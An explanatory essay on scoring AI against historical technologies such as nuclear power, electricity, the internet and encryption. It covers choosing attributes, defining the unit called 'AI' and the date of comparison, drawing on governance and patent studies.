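# Scoring advanced AI on the attributes used to compare historical technologies

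## What it means to score a technology, and how AI has been scored so far

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating, programming or planning. To predict how fast AI will spread and how much harm it could do, forecasters often ask which older technology it resembles and expect something similar to happen again. Writers have likened AI to fire, nuclear fission, the internet, aviation and electricity, and these comparisons lead to very different expectations. For example, factory owners took decades to reorganise their plants around electric motors, while the first atomic bomb test came in 1945, seven years after physicists discovered fission in 1938.

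Scoring is an attempt to make such comparisons checkable. Someone lists the features that matter, gives AI and each older technology a number for each feature, and works out which older technologies are most similar to AI. The arithmetic is trivial, and nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what the numbers should be.

### The terms, and a small example

A *reference class* is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new case. A *base rate* is the share of those cases in which some outcome occurred. Suppose a forecaster in 2005 wants to know whether governments will require licences to fly small drones. She puts drones in a class with passenger aircraft, amateur radio and bicycles. Governments license pilots and amateur radio operators but mostly do not license cyclists, so her base rate is two in three.

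To compare technologies as different as a hobbyist's drone and an airliner, she uses *attributes*, features that all of them have to some degree, and gives each technology a *score* on each attribute. She also needs a *codebook*, a set of written rules for exactly what a rater should score and what earns each number. For example, a rule might give a 1 for capital intensity to anything one person can buy with a month's wages. The scores below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and use a scale from 0 to 4.

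| Technology | Generality | Capital intensity | Destructive ceiling | Distance from the drone | Licence to operate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | ? |
| Amateur radio | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Bicycle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Mostly no |
| Passenger aircraft | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Yes |

The *distance* between two technologies is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores. For technologies A and B with scores a and b on n attributes:

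distance(A, B) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

The *nearest neighbour* is the past technology with the smallest distance from the new one. For the drone it is amateur radio, an analogy few people would have suggested. If the forecaster trusts only the nearest neighbour, she predicts licences, but the base rate for licences falls to one in two if she counts every technology within a distance of 2.

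A second rater might give the drone 2 for capital intensity and 2 for destructive ceiling. The distances would then be 3 for amateur radio, 3 for passenger aircraft and 4 for the bicycle. Changing two scores by one point each moves passenger aircraft from the most distant case to joint nearest. The raters may agree on the facts but have pictured different drones, with the second rater perhaps thinking of heavier machines. A better codebook would have prevented that.

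### Why a forecaster would bother

Picking a single analogy is quicker than scoring AI on each attribute. *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, describes AI as closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a nuclear device or a battleship. This is a sensible comparison of how widely people can use AI, and it fits the report's interest in past industrial revolutions. But a forecaster who accepts electricity on those grounds tends to take over the rest of its history too, including the fact that nobody has used it to destroy a city. How widely AI can be used doesn't determine how destructive it could be, so destructiveness needs a separate argument, which scoring requires the forecaster to make.

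A scorecard also lets two people see where they disagree. It is hard to argue directly about whether AI is like nuclear weapons or like electricity, but if one person scores AI a 4 on some attribute and the other scores it a 1, they can look up evidence on that attribute. A forecaster can also use different attributes for different questions. For example, capital intensity matters a lot for predicting how many actors will be able to build a technology, but much less for predicting whether it will raise productivity in hospitals.

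One drawback of this method is that whoever chooses the attributes has a large say in the result, because similarities on omitted attributes don't count. Another is that the formula above weighs all attributes equally, so one step of capital intensity can cancel one step of destructive ceiling. Equal weighting is a choice, and a rater who changes the weights has to justify the new ones too.

### Allen and Chan, 2017

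In the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, Allen and Chan (2017) rated four earlier transformative military technologies (nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology) on destructive potential, cost, complexity, dual use and difficulty of monitoring. Dual use means having both civilian and military or harmful uses. They then rated AI on the same attributes and called it a potential "worst-case scenario".

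A technology is a worst case when each of its attributes is at the end that gives a government more trouble. That means high destructive potential but low cost and complexity, since a cheap and simple technology is open to more actors. If the technology also has strong dual use, restrictions on the weapon hurt civilian industry, and if it is hard to monitor, a rival can cheat on any agreement. Nuclear weapons are as destructive as anything people have built, but they are expensive and difficult to make, and they involve fissile material, test explosions and missiles that outsiders can look for. A worst-case technology would have great destructive potential and none of those obstacles.

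The comparison therefore depends heavily on AI's entry for cost, which Allen and Chan give as "diverse, but potentially low". "Diverse" implies that some AI is expensive, and "potentially" makes low cost only a possibility. The phrase works as a warning to officials, who should prepare for the cheap case, but it is awkward as a score. A rater who needs a single number must choose whether to score the expensive systems, the cheap ones or some average of the two, and each choice places AI closer to a different set of past technologies.

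### Vermeer, 2024

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses coarser ratings. Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering on four attributes and answered nearly every question with yes or no.

| Technology | Security or safety risks | Dual use | High barriers to competing in development | Controllable physical assets |
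|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Decreasing over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Some of these answers look strange at first. The "No" on dual use for genetic engineering, for example, refers to biotechnology policy around the time of the 1975 Asilomar Conference. The yes/no format also leaves out intermediate answers, so the "No" on risks for the internet is firmer than Vermeer's text, which says that the internet may pose the *lowest* security risks of the four and that concerns about critical infrastructure arose later.

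The table has no row for AI. Vermeer compares AI with the other technologies in prose, and covers only generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. He likens AI to nuclear technology because both are dual use, both have an "extremely high threshold" of technology and expertise before they become viable, and some people regard both as a global catastrophic risk. They differ in that AI's end products are digital and commercial uses have driven its development, whereas military uses dominated the debate over nuclear governance. Like AI, the internet has non-physical end products and its development was mainly civilian, but few people foresaw risks to human safety at its origin. Encryption is also dual use and non-physical, though Vermeer judges that its national security risks are likely smaller in scale than AI's. AI and genetic engineering both have private developers who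 look to national and international bodies for guiding principles, and researchers who themselves point out the dangers.

From this prose one can fill in most of the missing row. AI gets a "Yes" for security or safety risks, for dual use and, going by its likeness to nuclear technology, for high barriers. Controllable physical assets is harder to score. Model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI system, are a digital file, which suggests "No", but the specialised chips on which companies train these systems are physical, which suggests "Yes". The table doesn't resolve this, because the internet has a "Yes" and encryption a "No" although Vermeer describes both as dependent on physical hardware. He explains that governments gained some control over the internet through its hardware but largely failed to stop the spread of cryptographic software. So the answers seem to reflect how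 control turned out. Nobody knows that yet for AI, and a codebook would have needed a rule for such cases.

### Where the scorecards disagree about AI

The clearest conflict is over how hard AI is to build. Allen and Chan rate the cost as potentially low. Vermeer, drawing on a 2018 article by the governance researcher Matthijs Maas, considers the threshold extremely high and lists this among AI's similarities to nuclear technology. The two assessments are incompatible unless they measure different things.

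The two assessments probably address different questions. Training a leading model from scratch takes a great deal of expertise and computing power, while running or adapting an already released model takes far less. Cost also differs from expertise, and Allen and Chan treat cost and complexity as separate attributes. Vermeer does not treat high barriers as settled. In applying his lessons, he considers one scenario in which AI needs substantial resources and another in which it has few barriers and still poses substantial risks. He also warns that control of hardware may fail if people can one day create dangerous models on general-purpose machines. His "extremely high threshold" is therefore best read as a description of the leading developers in 2024, and the "potentially low" of 2017 as a concern about everyone else.

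Applying the distance formula to Vermeer's table shows how much this matters. Yes counts as 1, no as 0, and the internet's "Decreasing over time" as ½. AI scores 1 for both risks and dual use throughout, while the two contested answers vary.

| Answers for AI | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High barriers, controllable assets | 0 | 1½ | 2 | 2 |
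| High barriers, no controllable assets | 1 | 2½ | 1 | 3 |
| Low barriers, controllable assets | 1 | 1½ | 1 | 1 |
| Low barriers, no controllable assets | 2 | 2½ | 0 | 2 |

AI matches nuclear technology on all four attributes in the top row and encryption on all four in the bottom row. In the middle rows, it matches both equally. Four yes/no attributes are too few to support a forecast, but scoring them shows what the dispute is about. People who agree that AI is risky and dual use can still choose opposite historical comparisons because they disagree about barriers and chips.

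Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at MIT, judge the barriers to AI to be low in their book *The Age of AI* (2021). In effect, they score AI on three attributes. According to Joshua Huminski's review in Diplomatic Courier, they describe AI as easy to develop and deploy, useful for both civilian and military purposes, and capable of significant destruction. They claim that no previous technology has combined all three.

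That is a strong historical claim, and Vermeer's table casts doubt on it. The table lists encryption as dual-use, with risks and no high barriers, so it appears to have all three properties. But a security risk is very different from "significant destructive potential", since strong encryption can hide a terrorist's messages without causing destruction itself. The claim therefore depends on how much destruction is enough to count. Genetic engineering is a stronger counterexample. In the same table it has low barriers and real risks, and it fails only because of a "No" on dual use, which describes the 1970s. If that answer were changed, and engineered organisms could do enough damage, genetic engineering would have all three properties. The claim that AI is without precedent would matter for forecasting because it would mean that no reference class fits. On this evidence, the claim looks too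 sensitive to thresholds to support that conclusion.

### Lessons for governments are easier to borrow than probabilities

Both detailed scorecards are meant to help governments decide what to do about AI. Allen and Chan propose that policy should preserve American technological leadership, support peaceful and commercial use, and mitigate catastrophic risk. Vermeer's main conclusions are conditional. If AI poses serious risks, needs substantial resources and involves physical assets that governments can control, then international arrangements like those for nuclear technology may suit it. If it poses minimal risks, a model like the internet's may be enough. He doesn't estimate how likely either case is, or say how often technologies with a certain profile led to war, accidents or rapid growth.

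Vermeer's choice of cases reflects this difference in purpose. He says he chose his four mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance for AI, and also because they differ enough to offer a wider range of lessons. That is a reasonable way to pick teaching examples, but a forecaster needs a class of technologies that someone could have drawn up without knowing which ones became famous. Vermeer chose his attributes in a similar way. He calls them a subset, selected because one or more of his four examples share them.

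Encryption illustrates both purposes. For two decades the United States classified encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Motivated users obtained strong encryption anyway, and American software firms probably lost sales abroad. After a critical report from the National Academies in 1996, the government largely removed the controls within a few years. Vermeer concludes that if AI turns out to be dangerous and easy to develop, governments should be wary of this model and may do better to look to genetic engineering, where researchers built shared norms. In the table of distances, though, that kind of AI is closest to encryption as long as it lacks controllable assets. The two findings are compatible because the nearest neighbour is a guess at what will happen if governments behave as they did before, and a policymaker may consult it in order to behave differently.

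Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, makes a related argument at greater length. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases, preprints and policy publications for works that draw explicitly on the nuclear domain for insights into AI governance, and ended up with 43. She left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, and works with no explicit recommendation for AI. She sorted the remainder by the problem they address:

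- how societies first tried to govern a transformative technology, as in the years between the discovery of fission and the failed plans of the late 1940s for international control of the atom
- rivalry between states and the strategies for surviving it
- international institutions and treaties, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the favourite model
- safety regulation at home, with lessons from nuclear power plants

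These works cite familiar similarities between AI and nuclear weapons: transformative potential, dual use, origins in scientific breakthroughs, strategic significance and the scale of possible harm. Most of the differences they cite are familiar too. AI is intangible and advances faster, private firms lead its development, inspectors would find it hard to monitor, and no shared shock comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about its risks. Critics of the analogy add that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon, while AI is a *general-purpose technology*, one that people use across many sectors, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions.

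Hatz replies to these critics that much of the literature does not require AI and nuclear technology to be alike. Theories of deterrence supply concepts for describing rivalry, even where the rivalry works differently. Past failures serve as warnings. The radical proposals of the 1940s for states to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body make equally ambitious ideas about AI respectable enough to discuss. Sometimes scholars learn from the differences, as when they examine the IAEA's methods and find that they would not transfer to software.

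This is persuasive as a defence of the governance literature, but it doesn't help a forecaster who wants a number. A warning can still hold when two cases differ greatly, whereas a base rate applies to a new case only if that case belongs with the ones the rate came from. Hatz also reports two methodological complaints that are most serious for forecasters. Toby Ord objects that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe object that the nuclear age is a sample of one.

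Her review also gives raters a reason for caution, because "the nuclear analogy" covers many different comparisons. Some works compare AI with the physics of the 1930s, others with power station safety, and others with arms control treaties, and these would get quite different scores for capital intensity or destructive ceiling. The popular parallel between AI chips and uranium is also only partial. Both are physical inputs that a government might restrict, but, as one work in her review points out, chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear equivalent.

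### A common scale and six older technologies

The published scorecards leave large gaps for forecasting. Allen and Chan, Vermeer, and the three-part test in *The Age of AI* all address, in some way, dual use, how hard a technology is to build, and harm. None of them rates how widely people can use a technology or how quickly it spreads, which are the first things to consider when predicting when AI will change the economy. They also don't rate how far a technology acts by itself, which hardly mattered for uranium but does for AI.

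Six attributes cover this ground:

- **Generality**: how wide a range of sectors and tasks a technology serves.
- **Diffusion speed**: how fast it passes from first availability to wide and intensive use.
- **Dual use**: how hard its civilian uses are to tell apart from its military or harmful ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have built a dataset on this attribute.
- **Autonomy**: how far it selects and carries out actions without step-by-step human direction.
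- **Capital intensity**: the money and physical plant an actor needs to build or use it.
- **Destructive ceiling**: the greatest harm it could plausibly cause, as distinct from the harm it has caused.

Each attribute's score runs from 0 (lowest) to 4 (highest). Five levels allow for intermediate answers such as "some", which a yes/no table can't record, and are few enough for a codebook to define each one. An entry like "diverse, but potentially low" is still vague. Where the evidence supports two different scores, it is more honest to keep both, as a lower and a higher defensible value, and check whether the choice between them changes the nearest neighbour. With six attributes, the largest possible distance between two technologies is 24.

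The comparison technologies are electricity, the internet, nuclear technology, biotechnology, cryptography and industrial chemistry. Four of them correspond to Vermeer's cases, although biotechnology is broader than genetic engineering, and cryptography is the science behind encryption products. Electricity is included because it is the usual comparison for people who expect AI to be broad and slow. Industrial chemistry has long produced fertilisers, medicines and poison gas with some of the same materials and equipment, so it is a useful check on claims that AI's mixture of civilian and military uses is new.

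This set is also hand-picked, so the objection to the published scorecards applies to it too. All six technologies succeeded, so a forecaster cannot use them to estimate how often technologies that attract great hopes then stall, as supersonic passenger flight did. With only six cases, the base rates are also crude, since reclassifying one case moves a rate by about 17 percentage points.

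## Deciding what counts as "AI" when it is scored as one technology

Before a rater can score AI on capital intensity, she has to decide what "AI" means. It can mean the whole field, including older programs that follow hand-written rules. It can also mean only machine learning, in which computers learn patterns from data, or only large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text. She can narrow it further to a single frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or to that model's weights. She could also score an agent, which is a model connected to tools such as a web browser and allowed to take a series of actions, or a product, which is a model packaged for a particular job. All of these depend on chips and data centres.

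The scores below are rough judgements on the scale from 0 to 4, meant only to show how much a score depends on what is counted as "AI".

| Unit scored as "AI" | Capital intensity | Autonomy | Dual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field as a whole | 0–4 | 0–3 | 1–4 |
| Machine learning | 0–4 | 0–3 | 1–4 |
| Large language models of all sizes, without tools | 1–4 | 1 | 4 |
| One frontier model, trained from scratch | 4 | 1 | 4 |
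| A copy of its weights | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| An agent with tools, rented from its developer | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A product, such as dictation software for hospitals | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chips and data centres | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Capital intensity is highest for whoever trains a frontier model, lower for someone who only runs a copy of the weights, and lowest for an agent's customer, who pays for what she uses. Both sides of the earlier dispute about barriers appear in this column, with Vermeer near the 4s and Allen and Chan near the 1s. Autonomy varies because a file of weights does nothing until someone runs it, a model without tools answers one request at a time, and an agent chooses its own next steps. Dual use barely changes until the last step, when a company builds a product for one purpose.

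On these three attributes, the agent and the data centre differ by 6 points out of a possible 12, even though the agent may be running in that data centre. For the two broadest units, a range of 0 to 4 gives no information because it covers the whole scale, and a compromise score of 2 doesn't describe anything that anyone builds.

### Which parts of AI would count as weapons

Researchers who study arms control have had to set explicit rules for which technologies to count. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's features affect whether states agree to limit it. Its appendix includes only technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution, which it dates from 1760. It defines a weapon as an object used to injure enemy personnel or damage equipment, and a platform as a combination of weapons and a vehicle or delivery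 system, such as a warship. The resulting 24 categories, from firearms to submarines, do not include AI.

They exclude four groups of technology:

- components that cannot be weapons by themselves, such as semiconductors or the fuel pump in a rocket
- enablers and enhancers, which improve other military capabilities, such as electricity, stealth and guidance systems
- support and logistics, such as railways, communications and codes
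- means of production, such as factories and high-performance computers

An excluded technology can still affect the score of a weapon that depends on it, but Vaynman and Volpe don't score the technology as a separate case. They exclude it partly because states have little reason to negotiate limits on something like electricity, which benefits all of them. They also wanted to avoid adding many easy successes for their theory, which predicts that arms control will fail for technologies that are hard to sort into civilian and military uses and deeply embedded in both the economy and the armed forces. In a quick trial, they coded semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers this way, and states had never seriously tried to limit any of them.

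These rules would exclude most of AI. The closest precedent is information technology, which Vaynman and Volpe regard as an enabler. They include it only in the form of cyber weapons, which are tools for breaking into or disrupting computer systems. The field of AI as a whole and machine learning would therefore count as enablers. Chips are components, and data centres are means of production. Model weights are best treated as components too, because they need other software and hardware before they can damage anything. The hospital's dictation software would be excluded entirely. An agent would count as a cyber weapon if a state used it to attack a network, and AI that flies an armed aircraft would count as part of a drone, a category that already covers autonomous flight.

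The same rules would remove half of the six comparison technologies. They would exclude electricity as an enabler, cryptography as support, and the internet as information technology. The remaining three, nuclear technology, biotechnology and chemistry, are the ones people most associate with mass killing. A forecaster who used these rules would guarantee that AI's closest match is a dangerous technology before scoring any attributes. The rules are reasonable for predicting arms control, but for predicting productivity they would exclude the most useful cases.

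Vaynman and Volpe's codebook has a safeguard that transfers well to AI. After finishing the other steps, a rater returns to the definition and considers whether a different boundary would change the scores. For air defence, they exclude laser weapons that are still largely experimental, and judge that including working versions later would not significantly change the coding. For AI, the effect of changing the boundary depends on the attribute. In the table above, replacing the frontier model with the rented agent lowers capital intensity from 4 to 1 and raises autonomy from 1 to 3, but does not change dual use. Vaynman and Volpe's coding also suggests that dual use is fairly robust, since cyber weapons, and drones since 2006, get the same codes as semiconductors. But their scale has only two values, high and low, so it could easily hide smaller differences.

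### Four ways to find an AI patent

Patent researchers face a similar choice when they sort millions of documents into AI and everything else. In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025) applied four existing methods to US patents granted from 1990 to 2019. Two of the methods come from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). The generality index in the table is higher when citations to the AI patents come from a wider spread of technical fields.

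| Method | What marks a patent as AI | Patents found | Generality index | Growth in the 2010s compared with the 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Terms such as "neural networks" | 54,145 | 0.81 | Faster |
| Science | Citations of AI research | 178,004 | 0.77 | Slower |
| WIPO | Keywords combined with technical classification codes | 158,652 | 0.76 | Faster |
| USPTO | A machine-learning classifier applied to text and citations | 595,047 | 0.73 | Slower |

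Together the four methods found about 732,000 patents, but only 10,062 of them, or 1.37%, were found by all four. Any two methods shared at most about 20% of their combined patents. Part of the reason for the low overlap is that the keyword set is small. Even if the other three sets had contained all of it, the four would have shared only about 7% of the total. But fewer than a fifth of the keyword patents appear in all three of the other sets, so the methods also differ in which patents they place at the core.

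The choice of definition seems to have little effect on generality. Across the four sets, Hötte and colleagues' generality index runs from 0.73 to 0.81 when they use broad technical fields, and from 0.95 to 0.97 when they use narrow ones. Differences this small would probably not change a score on a five-point scale, and all four sets fit the description of AI as a general-purpose technology. The largest set has the lowest index, so a broader definition did not make AI look more general.

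The definition strongly affects how big AI appears and how fast it seems to be growing. In 2019, AI made up between 3% and 17% of US patents, depending on the method. A forecaster using keywords would have seen AI invention accelerate during the 2010s, while one using the USPTO method would have seen it slow down. The data end before ChatGPT's release, and patents don't record how widely people use an invention.

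Other studies show a similar spread. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, searched for 36 keywords naming AI techniques and found 42,971 inventions among 30 million first patent filings worldwide from 1974 to 2018, or about 0.14%. The British government's patent analysis *AI Skills for Life and Work* puts AI at 20.3% of patents in 2023, up from 5.2% in 2014. Its definition of AI includes applications in areas such as surgery, vehicles and robotics. The two studies also cover different periods and patent offices, so the broader definition explains only part of the gap.

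Better software will not settle what counts as AI, because its accuracy is measured against labels, and someone has to decide what those labels mean. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on patents that people had labelled by hand. It does well when judged against such labels. About 97% of the patents it marks as AI are correct, and it finds about 91% of those it should.

Legal definitions can also influence the scores. The European Union's AI legislation, which Hötte and colleagues quote, describes an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy". One British government department counts only systems that are adaptable and autonomous, while the UK's National Cyber Security Centre asks whether a system performs tasks usually associated with human intelligence. A rater who adopts the department's definition excludes the least autonomous systems before scoring,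 so a high score for autonomy would partly reflect the definition.

### Electricity or the dynamo, nuclear physics or the bomb

The older technologies need the same treatment. Electricity is a physical phenomenon with an industry built on it, and a dynamo is a machine that turns motion into current. Electricity deserves a 4 for generality, but a dynamo does only one thing and is widely useful because of the motors, lamps and other devices that people connect to it. The capital required also depends on which part of electricity is scored, ranging from very little for a lamp to a lot for a power station.

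Someone who expects AI to spread slowly because electricity did should specify which part of electrification she means. Factories took decades to adopt electricity, so the matching comparison is firms' adoption of AI products. The delay is weak evidence about how quickly developers can build a better model. Electrical inventions also developed at different rates. According to Hötte and colleagues, the economist Sergio Petralia found both fast-developing and stagnant inventions within the broad patent class for electricity.

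"Nuclear" is even more ambiguous. It can mean nuclear physics, a body of knowledge that anyone can study in a library, or the bomb, which would score near 0 for dual use because it has no ordinary civilian counterpart. Vaynman and Volpe score the nuclear fuel cycle, the facilities that produce and process fuel. Most modern power plants need uranium with 3% to 5% of the isotope U-235, and a plant that enriches uranium to that level can keep enriching it until it is suitable for a weapon. They therefore code nuclear technology as hard to separate into civilian and military uses.

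That is the right unit for studying inspections. But a rater who then gives "nuclear" a 4 for destructive ceiling has based the dual-use score on the enrichment plant and the destruction score on the bomb. If she compares these scores with those of a single AI model, she is comparing a whole weapons programme with one object.

### Composites that nobody has built

The same thing happens to AI when raters look for evidence one attribute at a time. A rater may take capital intensity from the largest data centre, autonomy from the best agent, diffusion speed from a free chatbot and destructive ceiling from a model that someone expects in ten years. Each score is defensible for the example it came from, but no actual system has all four. The agent's customer doesn't have to buy the data centre, and the chatbot that spread quickly may be unable to act on its user's behalf.

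This is the composite error, and it damages forecasts because the scores support conflicting predictions. High capital intensity suggests that a few organisations will control AI, as with nuclear weapons, while very fast diffusion suggests that almost everyone will have it. Both may be true of different units, but a reader who applies them to a single technology could reach a contradictory forecast.

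Choosing the lowest score for each attribute is no better. A rater who scores autonomy by looking at a file of weights and dual use by looking at dictation software will find AI reassuring, but her combined scores also describe a technology that doesn't exist.

A good objection to splitting AI into parts is that the danger may come from how the parts work together. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that the concern about AI arises from a possible combination of properties, such as working across many domains, using external tools, carrying out long sequences of actions and being widely deployed. Model weights and chips each score 0 for autonomy, but an agent that needs both scores 3, so a rater who examined only the parts would miss the agent's autonomy.

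Scoring products separately can also hide the risk that they fail together. A hospital's dictation software and a bank's customer service tool may each look harmless, but if both run on the same model, a fault in it could disrupt both at once. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. Their argument is conceptual and they give no probabilities, but it shows that the individual product is sometimes the wrong unit to score.

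It doesn't justify the composite, however. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves warn against combining the different routes to catastrophe into one equation, since people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. The better response is to treat the combination as the unit. Vaynman and Volpe do this for air defence, which combines missiles with radar that cannot itself destroy anything. Similarly, the EU text treats a larger machine containing AI as one AI system if the machine would not function without the AI component.

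A combination of scores is legitimate if the rater can name one system, say who operates it, and defend every score for that system under that operator. An agent that a developer runs on its own newest model meets this test, and may well score high on capital intensity, autonomy and dual use together. A forecaster can also score a future system if she first describes it and bases all its scores on the same assumptions.

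### Choosing the unit from the question

The unit scored as "AI" should be whatever someone would need to have for the forecast outcome to happen. The rater writes down the outcome, identifies the actor who would bring it about, and scores what that actor needs to build, obtain or run. She then chooses historical cases at the same level.

| Forecast question | Unit of AI | Historical unit at a similar level |
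|---|---|---|
| When will AI raise output across many industries? | Products in use at firms | Electric motors in factories |
| How many organisations will be able to build a leading model? | A frontier model with the chips and data centre needed to train it | The nuclear fuel cycle |
| Who will be able to misuse a model after its developer releases the weights? | The weights and the hardware to run them | Encryption software |
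| Could a system cause serious harm that its operator did not intend? | An agent with its tools and permissions | A computer worm that spreads by itself |
| Will states agree to limit military AI? | The weapon or platform that contains the AI | Armed drones and cyber weapons |

Some questions need more than one row of scores. For example, a forecast of catastrophe through misuse depends on how many organisations can build a dangerous model and how many people can then obtain it. The rater should score building and obtaining the model as two units and forecast each step, because an average of their capital intensities would describe neither. She should then repeat the scoring with the closest alternative unit, such as a rented agent instead of downloaded weights. If the nearest neighbour changes, she should report both results and the definition that produced each.

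## Choosing the date at which AI and older technologies are scored

After choosing the unit, a rater has to choose a date. Nuclear technology was a laboratory finding in 1939 and an industry with thermonuclear weapons by 1960. A score for "nuclear" without a year could refer to either, and AI is changing quickly enough to have the same problem.

### Three ways to line up the dates

The simplest convention is to score every technology as it is today. This approach can draw on the best evidence and suits questions about the present, such as which existing laws could cover AI. But it compares a technology that is still changing fast with others that settled decades ago.

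A rater can also compare technologies at the same age, counting from first use. This suits questions about what happens next, because we know what happened in the following decade for each older technology. But it is hard to decide when AI began. Vermeer dates it as a serious research field to the 1950s, but describes recent generative systems such as ChatGPT as a step change. If we count from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, AI is almost four years old. The matching year for nuclear weapons, first used in 1945, is 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own and ended the American monopoly. If we count from the 1950s, AI is about 70 years old, and the matching year for nuclear weapons falls in the 2010s.

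The third convention compares AI as forecast for a future year, such as 2035, with older technologies at maturity. It suits questions about long-run effects, but it relies on a prediction for AI and on historical evidence for the older technologies.

### Nuclear technology at four dates

The unit in this table is a national nuclear programme, including the fuel cycle and any weapons it supplies. The scores are rough judgements, and a dash means there was nothing yet to score.

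| Attribute | 1939 | 1945 | 1960 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Diffusion speed | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Dual use | – | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital intensity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Destructive ceiling | 0–4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

In 1939, fission needed only laboratory equipment, and physicists did not know whether a bomb was practical. That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that one bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, but that such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft. A careful rater at the time could have given only a wide range for the most destruction fission might cause. By 1945 the United States had spent enormous sums developing atomic bombs and had destroyed two cities with them.

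The score for dual use rose later. Vaynman and Volpe date the emergence of civilian nuclear energy programmes to 1954, and by 1957 the CIA judged that a country with fairly large reactors and processing plants needed relatively little more investment to start a weapons programme. The score for capital intensity falls from 4 to 3 because gas centrifuges made enriching uranium cheaper from the 1970s, although enrichment plants are still expensive enough that some raters would keep the 4.

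Nuclear technology's profile moves by 3 to 6 points between 1939 and 1945, by 5 between 1945 and 1960, and by 1 in the 66 years since, counting only attributes scored at both dates. It therefore matters little whether a rater scores mature nuclear technology as it was in 1960 or as it is today. But a same-age comparison with a young AI uses the early scores, where an error of a few years can change the nearest neighbour.

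### Vermeer's table contains several dates

Vermeer scores genetic engineering "No" on dual use as of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on restrictions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. In a footnote, Vermeer warns that the technology and perceptions of the threat have changed since then, which makes the lessons of this case "quite nuanced".

The date explains less than the footnote suggests. States agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, three years before Asilomar, and Vaynman and Volpe judge peaceful and military biotechnology hard to tell apart throughout the period from 1915 to 2020. Vermeer reaches a different answer because he also narrows the unit, deliberately treating recombinant DNA and human embryo editing separately from synthetic biology and its applications, including biological weapons. He also says in the present tense that embryo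 editing is not dual use, so moving his date to 2024 would not by itself turn the "No" into a "Yes". A rater assessing whether engineered organisms could become weapons would have to change the unit too.

His entry for the internet's barriers, "Decreasing over time", describes a trend. The US government paid for the early research and was a key first customer for networks that would otherwise have been risky ventures, which supports scoring the barriers as high (1) in the 1970s. Later, commercial customers helped lower costs, and in 1995 the government privatised its main research network. If the barriers eventually fell to 0, a score of ½ would not describe either period well.

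The choice of date affects the distances. In the earlier example, an AI with low barriers and controllable physical assets is 2 points from the internet of the 1970s but 1 point from the later internet. If the rater uses the later internet, it ties with nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering, so the AI has no single nearest neighbour.

Vermeer's "No" for the internet's security risks describes only the early internet. His table therefore scores the internet's risks at its beginning, its barriers as a trend over time, and genetic engineering as it was in 1975. This barely affects his governance lessons, which he draws from each history separately, but it makes differences between the columns unreliable.

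### Scoring one phase at a time

Vaynman and Volpe account for change by dividing a technology's history into phases and giving each phase its own scores. Under their codebook, a weapon's debut is the date it was first available for operational use, and raters note earlier research and testing separately. Raters then look for important innovations, changes in production or use, and the point when the technology moved between civilian and military use.

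A technology enters a new phase only when its dual-use scores change. Air defence advanced considerably between 1940 and 2020, but it has one phase because its scores never changed. Of the 24 technologies, only biological technology, drones, firearms, rockets and space technology have two phases, which makes 29 episodes in total.

Rockets and space technology show why the phases are useful. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and facilities to launch spacecraft and long-range missiles. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Americans wanted to inspect both missile and space launch sites, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles were kept in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and used well-known launch sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

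Space technology changed in the opposite direction at about the same time. Early satellites had distinct military and civilian designs, and the superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 without provisions for checking compliance. During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock with satellites, so they could repair a satellite or sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

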